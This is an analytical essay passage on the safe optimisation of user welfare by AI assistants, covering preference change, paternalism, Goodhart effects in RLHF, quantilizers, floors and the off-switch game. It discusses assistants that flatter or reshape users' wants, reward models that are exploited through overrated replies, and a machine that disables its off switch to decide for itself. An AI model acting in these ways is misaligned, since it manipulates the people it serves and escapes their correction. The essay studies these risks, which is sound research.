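Regret is a sensible measure when people's values stay the same, but it can mislead when the assistant changes them. Joan doesn't regret her month of heavy use, but a system trained to reduce regret could have achieved that by giving her better advice or by making her someone who doesn't mind bad advice. The model would need some record of what she wanted before it began to influence her, and a rule for when to stop relying on that record.

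People who would benefit most from a coach may never choose one, or may switch it off just when it becomes useful. In January, Joan could tell the assistant to refuse if she asks to switch modes in March. But that would let her January self control her March self, who might have changed her mind for good reasons. Anderson and colleagues let users override the mode at any time, which preserves their freedom but gives up some of the protection they may have wanted.

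*Positive Alignment*, by researchers at several universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that developers should build AI systems that actively support human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. Individuals and communities would decide what flourishing means for them, and many bodies would share oversight instead of one holding it all. The paper distinguishes between guidance that users have authorised to help them act on their deeper goals and goals that experts impose on them.

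This answer appeals to people who fear that one company will decide how everyone should live. But a system that talks to Joan for hours a day may shape the deeper goals meant to guide it. She could sincerely authorise it in June to pursue aims it had encouraged in May. "Flourishing" is also broad enough for both Joans to claim it, one because she sings with friends and the other because she has never felt so well understood.

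### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that systems which people use for a long time will inevitably affect their preferences, so developers should control how those preferences change. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants to practical goals, a sense of identity and lasting values. A system would try to improve the person's wellbeing within five constraints:

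- It should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- The person should endorse the result when looking back.
- Its influence should stay within set limits.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep her options open.

Joan's case shows why one constraint would not be enough. Looking back after the month, she endorses heavy use, so the system passes that test for the same reason that it would win her later approval. The limit on influence works differently. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with a baseline, such as what they would have been with minimal intervention:

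gap at time t = distance between expected preferences with the system and expected preferences under the baseline

The gap must stay below a maximum at every moment, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay within a limit. If we measure the gap by Joan's rating of heavy use, it is 9 − 2 = 7 after a month. A maximum of 3 would prevent the chatbot from changing her that much, however slowly.

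The same limit would stop an assistant from helping her love daily singing, because her rating of that also rises from 2 to 9. It could even stop an assistant from helping a gambler lose interest in betting. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. In education, they suggest comparing a system with a human tutor instead. That seems sensible, but whoever picks the baseline and the limits decides much of what counts as a good change. Kanwal and Tran say these choices are partly value judgements, and they leave the numbers to future work.

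### Paternalism and the loss of GPT-4o

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for her own good without her consent. Concern about it became concrete in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some found the new model cold, and others said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. A few months earlier, it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the update flattered people. Anderson and colleagues take both sets of complaints as a sign that people want different roles from an assistant and should be able to choose one.

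GPT-4o's flattery may have made some of the protesters dependent on it, but a want doesn't become worthless because its object helped to create it. People who move away from a close friend wouldn't miss that friend if they had never met, yet few people would call their sadness a mistake. Someone who was lonely or housebound may have got real comfort from GPT-4o and had little to replace it with. The distress of losing it was also bad for the people who felt it, whether or not the attachment had been good for them.

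The protests are weak evidence that the model was good for its users in general. People who loved the model had much more reason to speak up than people who had wasted months on it or hardly noticed the change. We would also expect users to become strongly attached to a product whether it helped them or made them dependent. To tell whether the model had helped users or made them dependent, OpenAI would have needed to know how their sleep, friendships and work had changed since they started using the model, and how they fared after a gradual break.

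OpenAI may also have replaced GPT-4o for reasons that weren't paternalistic, such as its running costs or a belief that the new model was better. It had a financial reason to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, so doing that doesn't prove it respected their autonomy. Withdrawing the model would have been paternalistic if OpenAI had done it to protect users who understood the risks and still wanted it. Even then, the case for intervening would be stronger for a user who was losing touch with reality than for one who just enjoyed warm replies.

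A reasonable rule would give the most authority to the person as she is when someone proposes to change her. Joan's chatbot should not make her a heavy user without asking, because the present Joan is the only one it can ask, and she doesn't want that. But if she has already become one, it should not secretly wean her off. It could tell her that she used to sing on Thursdays, ask whether she misses it, and offer to help her cut down. If the company decides to withdraw the chatbot, it should give her notice and time to adjust.

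The weakness of this rule is that it could reward whoever changes Joan first. A company could get her hooked on its product in May and defend it in June by pointing out that she wants it. Something like a fiduciary duty would help, because the company would remain answerable for how it had changed her even while it respected what she now wanted. The rule also gives less guidance when Joan has conflicting wants at the same time, as when she opens the chatbot at midnight and wishes she wouldn't. In that case she can ask an assistant to help her resist the habit, and it would be following her request if it reminded her to go to bed.

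## Can welfare that resists measurement be optimised safely?

Suppose Joan has told her assistant which of her wants should count. The assistant still has to turn them into a score before it can look for plans that raise the score. The score may leave out something she cares about, such as her independence, or it may include everything but get some of it wrong. Joan may also face a choice where neither option is better for her and they aren't equally good either, so no correct score exists. Better data can help with the first two problems but not the third.

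Errors in a score do more damage when a system optimises the score than when somebody only reads it. A doctor who reads that Joan's comfort is 6 when it is really 5 will probably treat her much the same. A system that searches thousands of plans for the highest score will tend to pick one whose score overstates her comfort.

### When the score leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute makes her better off, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A designer has a machine maximise a score that depends on only some of them. If the world eventually settles into a stable state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the score.

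Suppose Joan's comfort c and autonomy a can total at most 10. Her welfare is √c + √a, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Her assistant's score counts only comfort.

| Comfort (the score) | Autonomy | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The assistant helps Joan at first, but by the time comfort reaches 8, she is no better off than when it started. At 10, she is very comfortable but makes no decisions for herself. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see no sign of a problem.

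Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example about a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but they score only the first two because these are easier to measure. Overall value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the highest possible overall value is 20, with 5 of each attribute. Maximising the score instead gives about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for diversity and wellbeing, a total of about 14.1.

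The losses in both examples are limited because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or very bad for the person, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Suppose somebody could confine or sedate Joan, so that her autonomy could fall far below zero, and each further loss of autonomy hurt her more while each extra unit of comfort helped her less. If an assistant kept trading her autonomy for comfort, her welfare would fall without limit.

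This is a reason to worry more about leaving out suffering than about leaving out pleasures. If a score leaves out Joan's enjoyment of music, optimising the score can at worst take away all of that enjoyment, but omitting agony could leave her far worse off.

The theorems assume that the attributes compete and that the machine optimises completely. Joan's comfort and autonomy often don't compete, since a better treatment for her back would improve both. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows for such gains while some resources are unused, but a machine that optimises completely will use up those resources. An assistant that can only send messages is far from using up all the resources, so the theorems are better evidence about powerful optimisers than about today's phone apps.

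### Why rare large errors are worse than frequent small ones

A score can cover everything that matters and still contain errors. In the standard theory of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(k × score), where k measures how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Suppose a reward model scores a flattering reply 0.1 too high. The error multiplies the reply's odds by about 1.1 if k is 1, and by about 148 if k is 50. Halpern and colleagues warn that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow in this way.

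The size of the typical error is a poor guide to how dangerous the errors are. Suppose an assistant searches a million plans for Joan, and the plans' true values to her follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one version, every score also has a random error that follows the same bell curve. The top-scoring plan will score about 6.9, but its true value to Joan will be, on average, about half that, or 3.4.

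In another version, the scores are exactly right except for one plan in 10,000, where a flaw adds a random amount between 10 and 1,000. The average error is about 0.05, compared with 0.8 in the first version. But the hundred flawed plans have the hundred highest scores, and the top-scoring plan has the largest flaw or close to it. Its true value averages about 0.1, hardly better than a plan picked at random. A developer who checked 500 plans by hand would have a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw.

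Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as true welfare plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. If the error is heavy-tailed and true welfare is not, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score while users do no better than before training.

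The usual penalty for changing a chatbot's behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of its replies have moved from their original values. Kwa and colleagues show why that penalty may not prevent the problem. Suppose one reply in a million has a mistaken score of a million. Training could make that reply appear once in a thousand times and leave the chatbot's other behaviour almost unchanged. The divergence would be only about 0.006, but the average score would rise by about 1,000.

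If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true welfare, and welfare itself is light-tailed but has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises expected welfare without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. For example, flattery may raise a reply's score while making the advice worse.

They also tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, scoring 30,000 random strings of text with each and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result. They then used a search algorithm to look for text that the larger model would overrate. Using the best result 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. This is reassuring about those models, but light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed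 too, and rewards based on events in the world may behave differently from rewards for text.

Later work also finds that the tails matter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which optimisation stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail becomes heavier, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. A system looking for treatments might therefore do well with a rough score if a few treatments were far better than the rest, as a cure for cluster headaches would be. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes an example in which a reward looks predictive during training, but optimising it lowers the rate at which people would actually accept the outputs.

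One remedy is to set a maximum score for each reply. If the maximum is 10, the reply that scored a million adds only about 0.01 to the average when it appears once in a thousand replies. Limiting the average instead would not help, because a few extremely overrated replies could still raise it to the limit. Developers should be more careful about setting a minimum score. If the minimum is −5, advice that wastes Joan's afternoon could score the same as advice that puts her in hospital.

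### When people know what the score is for

Errors can also grow because people respond to being measured. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer argue that governments should not try to maximise a nation's total happiness. In *The use of happiness research for public policy* (2012), they object that happiness researchers tend to imagine a benevolent dictator making policy. Real governments have their own incentives, so maximising an indicator won't necessarily produce good policy.

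Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that a national happiness index can no longer be trusted once raising it becomes the government's goal. Citizens then have a reason to answer strategically, and governments to manipulate the index. For example, a pensioner who wants more money for clinics might call herself miserable, and a government might hold the survey just after a public holiday or leave prisoners out of it.

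This argument is about incentives, so we can't infer from it how large the distortion would be. In a survey of thousands of people, one pensioner's answer barely changes the index, so she gains little by exaggerating. The government gains more from manipulating the result, since it can change the whole survey.

A personal assistant gives its user a much stronger reason to exaggerate, because her answers directly affect what she gets. If Joan's clinic gives priority to patients who rate their lives below 3, she may soon learn to answer 2. The company that makes the assistant is in the same position as the government, since it chooses the questions and when to ask them. *Political economy of happiness* (2022) argues that citizens will benefit from happiness research only if political parties compete and the policy goes through the normal democratic process. The nearest equivalent for an assistant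 would be an independent body that surveys users with questions the developer doesn't train on.

### Choices that no single score can describe

Suppose Joan can stay near her choir or move near her sister, and after months of thought she finds neither option better. She then learns that the flat near her sister gets a little more sun than she expected. She is pleased, but she still doesn't think she ought to move. A system might have judged the two options equally good and scored each 7. But if they were exactly equal, even this small improvement would make moving better.

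Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz used it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to argue that some options are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks that many such options can be compared, but that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On either view, no single score can describe Joan's choice, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

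One option may really be better, and Joan may simply not know which. That must sometimes be why people are undecided, and in that case a trial month near her sister would help her. But people can know both options very well and remain undecided, as someone might after living in each place for ten years. John Broome suggests that in such cases it may be vague which option is better. An assistant probably can't tell which explanation is right, but recording "equal" would be wrong under any of them.

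Ordinary preference comparisons make it hard to tell whether someone is indifferent between two options or finds them incomparable. If Joan has to choose, she may pick each option half the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula will give them equal scores. Developers could check by repeating the question with a slightly better flat. If she was indifferent before, she should now nearly always choose to move. If she still picks each option about half the time, the options may be incomparable for her, or she may be choosing carelessly.

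A system can use a set of utility functions instead of one, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) do in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. For Joan, one function might give the most weight to family and another to friends.

| Option | Family first | Friends first |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near the choir | 4 | 8 |
| Move near her sister | 8 | 4 |
| Move near her sister, sunnier flat | 8.5 | 4.5 |
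| Move to a town halfway between | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Move to a cheap town far from both | 3 | 3 |

One rule removes an option only if another is better on every function. It removes the cheap town, and also the darker flat, because the sunnier one is better on both functions. It leaves the other three options unranked. A stricter rule keeps only options that are best on at least one function, so it also removes the halfway town. Joan might resent this, because a compromise can be a sensible choice even if it isn't best on any single function.

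If the two columns were averaged, the sunnier flat would win with 6.5. But if family had 40 per cent of the weight and friends 60, staying would win by 6.4 to 6.1. There may be no fact about Joan that makes either set of weights correct.

### Why some ethical rankings contradict themselves

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems which make high-stakes decisions about people should not have a single exact objective. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that some attractive principles about populations contradict one another. One of these theorems can be illustrated with four worlds, where 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad:

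1. A thousand people each have a welfare of 90.
2. The same thousand have 91, and there are also a million people with 1.
3. All 1,001,000 people have 2.
4. All 1,001,000 people have 3.

World 2 seems no worse than world 1, because the original people gain and the new people have lives worth living. World 3 seems at least as good as world 2, because it is equal and nearly everyone gains. World 4 is better than world 3 because everyone is happier. But many people think that world 1, where people have excellent lives, is at least as good as a world of any size where lives are barely worth living, such as world 4. Together, these four judgements imply that world 4 is better than itself.

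Eckersley expects similar conflicts wherever people care about several things that they can't reduce to one. One could also arise within a single life if we replace the people with days and ask whether a long enough run of barely pleasant days is better than a few excellent years. Learning from human judgements doesn't remove the conflict. If people make all four comparisons as described, any single score fitted to their answers must contradict at least one of them, and people may not notice which one.

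Eckersley proposes that the objective should leave some comparisons undecided. At least two must be undecided, because if only the comparison between worlds 1 and 2 were, the other three judgements would still imply that world 1 is better than world 2.

A system could instead give each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 1/4 or more. With n judgements in the circle, at least one must be 1/n or more.

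One objection is that whatever a system does implies a trade-off, even if its objective leaves the options unranked. A clinic that gives its last appointment to Joan has in effect ranked her need above Peter's, and leaving the appointment empty helps neither. Eckersley admits that it is hard to know how a system should act in such cases. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, treat the options as equal or look for a clearly better one, but he thinks none of these is ideal.

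Although a system can't avoid making choices, the reply doesn't show that each choice must follow from one exact exchange rate. The clinic can toss a coin between Joan and Peter today without committing to any rate for trading her pain against his work. It could also tell them that it tossed a coin, which a system that treated its scores as exact would have no reason to do.

Acting without a complete ranking can leave a person worse off, though. Suppose Joan's assistant accepts any swap that doesn't look worse. It could trade the sunnier flat near her sister for staying near the choir, since neither is better, and later trade staying for the darker flat. Joan would then have a worse flat than the one she began with. The assistant can prevent this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. Eckersley also thinks such systems may need to keep records and to regret past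 choices in light of what they have since learned.

### Letting the person decide

An assistant that is unsure what is good for Joan can ask before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would have a reason to ask first. The machine can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. As in an assistance game, its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

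Suppose the assistant thinks a new drug has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to Joan and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If Joan always knows whether the drug is good for her, asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will refuse the drug if it would harm her. If she judges wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e. The assistant should therefore ask her as long as she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time.

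Now suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the drug is good. Acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10e, so asking is better only if she is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person. If the person is fallible, the case for deferring weakens as the machine becomes more certain, and sometimes it should not defer at all. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not let the child switch it off.

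Overconfidence is dangerous even in a machine whose only goal is its user's good. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a machine learned from 30 noisy preferences and then chose to act, do nothing or defer. A version that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues also show that if communicating carries a penalty, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person.

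Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at proposing plans worth approving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that in their game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. If the machine could learn this another way, it might disable the off switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

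The game also assumes that the person's judgement is at least partly independent of the machine. A sycophantic chatbot could have persuaded Joan of the plan, or changed what she wants, before asking her to approve it. If the options are incomparable, there is no correct answer for her to reveal. But asking her still lets her choose which life to have, and she may value that more than any difference between the flats.

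### Choosing at random among good plans

A different safeguard is to search less hard for the best plan. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a design called a quantilizer. It starts from a baseline, such as the plans human carers would make and how often they would make them. It ranks these plans by score and chooses at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times the baseline's when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

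The limit is 1/q because choosing from the top tenth can make any plan at most ten times as likely to be chosen as before. The limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. The table uses the million plans for Joan to show what this caution gains and loses, measured by the average true value of the chosen plan.

| How the assistant chooses | Frequent small errors | Rare large errors |
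|---|---|---|
| The top-scoring plan | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| At random from the top 1 per cent | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| At random from the top 10 per cent | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Choosing at random loses much of the benefit when the errors are small, but keeps most of it when a few errors are huge. The right q also depends on how much harm a flawed plan does. Suppose each of the hundred flawed plans would reduce Joan's welfare by a further 1,000. The expected harm from the baseline is then 0.1. All the flawed plans are in the top 1 per cent and make up a hundredth of it, so choosing from that group does 10 of harm on average, far more than the 2.6 she gains. Choosing from the top 10 per cent does 1 of harm on average and leaves her about 0.8 better off overall.

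The guarantee limits harm only relative to the baseline. *When to use quantilization* argues that the score can safely omit a harm only if the people who supply the baseline don't often cause it. If human carers often overlook loneliness and the score omits it too, a quantilizer will copy their neglect and may make it up to ten times as common.

According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers also do badly when they choose repeatedly. If Joan's assistant had a 1 per cent chance of picking a harmful plan each day, the chance of at least one in a year would be over 97 per cent. Ten choices from the top tenth could also make a particular harmful sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as in the baseline, compared with at most ten times for a single choice. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming that the harm from each decision is independent of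 the others. That assumption would often be wrong for Joan, since a missed dose matters more after a week of bad sleep.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a related design that needs no human baseline. The machine visits every available state, then picks at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If 1 per cent of the states have false rewards, the best threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1 − √0.01 = 0.9. The average loss approaches zero as false rewards become rarer. However, because the machine has to try every option first, the design is unsuitable when some of the options are dangerous drugs.

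It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer from a modern language model, which a participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter calls an open problem. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and explores systems that have no utility function.

### Floors, and avoiding the worst outcomes

A floor forbids plans that would push something important below a set level. Suppose Joan's assistant still scores only comfort but may not let her autonomy fall below 4. It will stop at a comfort of 6, where her welfare is √6 + √4 = 4.45, close to the best possible 4.47 and well above the 3.16 she would get without the floor. Setting the floor doesn't require anyone to decide how much autonomy is worth compared with comfort. A floor can also rule out options when no single ranking exists. For example, Joan can refuse any home where she can't manage the stairs, even if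 she hasn't decided between family and friends.

The assistant will still push autonomy down to the floor, so a floor in the wrong place can do harm. If the measure of autonomy can be wrong by 1, the floor should be at 5 to guarantee a true level of 4. And a floor reduces the danger that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe only for attributes that somebody has already thought of. If the designers forgot Joan's friendships, the assistant could take time from those instead to make her more comfortable.

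Floors can also conflict. Peter might set one floor that keeps his pain at 6 or less and another that keeps his clarity at 5 or more. On a bad day no dose may satisfy both, and his assistant will have to decide which to break. When several people use a system, protecting one from severe harm may mean letting another fall below the floor. A system that only recommends options satisfying every floor would have nothing to recommend in these cases, when its users most need help.

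Nearly every treatment carries some risk of severe harm, so a floor that allowed no such risk would rule out most of medicine. A system can instead compare how bad the worst outcomes are and how likely they are, as reward models do when they rank answers by the low end of a range. Suppose one drug is always worth 4 to Joan, and another is worth 6 in 199 cases out of 200 and −100 in the other. The second drug has the higher average, 5.47. It also has the higher result at the first percentile, 6, because the −100 outcome occurs in only 0.5 per cent of cases. But the average of its worst 1 per cent of cases is (−100 + 6)/2 = −47, so a system that used this average would choose the first drug.

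This method's weakness is that it requires knowing how likely the disaster is. If a harm happens once in 10,000 cases, a developer needs about 30,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. A learned model may also be least accurate in situations that were rare in its training data. Doing nothing can have terrible outcomes too. A system that avoided every drug with a rare side effect could leave someone in severe pain for years, so it has to compare the worst outcomes of acting with those of waiting.

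### Stopping early and asking again

In the first table, raising Joan's comfort was good for her until it reached 5. If her assistant had stopped there and asked what mattered now, using the incomplete score would not have harmed her. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise notes that early in training a high score goes with genuine quality.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when stopping and asking is enough. They measure how much a person gains from using slightly more of the shared resources on each attribute. When comfort is 2 and autonomy is 8, welfare rises at a rate of about 0.35 per unit of comfort and 0.18 per unit of autonomy, so the assistant should work on comfort. When both are 5, the rates are equal at 0.22, so it should stop. They prove that small steps make the person better off if the score always includes the attributes that matter most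 at that moment and someone updates it often enough.

The proof assumes that the machine is efficient, meaning that it gives up autonomy only as far as it must to gain comfort. Without this assumption, a machine could destroy a great deal of autonomy for a tiny gain in comfort before anyone checked, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off at once. The machine must also change the world slowly relative to how often people check. If Joan's assistant raises comfort by one unit between checks, it may overshoot from 5 to 6, which lowers her welfare by only 0.02, whereas going from 5 to 10 between checks would lower it by 1.31.

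Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that keeps everything outside its score unchanged, so that any rise in the score is a real gain. If Joan began with a comfort of 2, an autonomy of 6 and 2 unused units of the budget, the assistant could raise her comfort to 4 and leave her autonomy alone. That would use up the budget, and the assistant could do no more. In theory, regularly giving the machine a new score as well would lead to the best possible outcome, because each score could include both the attribute where extra resources would help most and the one where losing them would do the least harm. But a machine can't keep something unchanged unless it can detect changes in it, and often nobody knows how to detect the parts of welfare that the score omits.

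Asking again works best when the harm is visible and reversible. Joan can tell after a week that a new drug makes her drowsy, and she can stop taking it. She may not notice that she is losing touch with her friends, and if her assistant has changed what she wants, she may no longer mind. The check should include something other than the score, such as how often she sees people or what she said she wanted at the start. The assistant should also ask before any step she can't undo, such as selling her flat to move near her sister.
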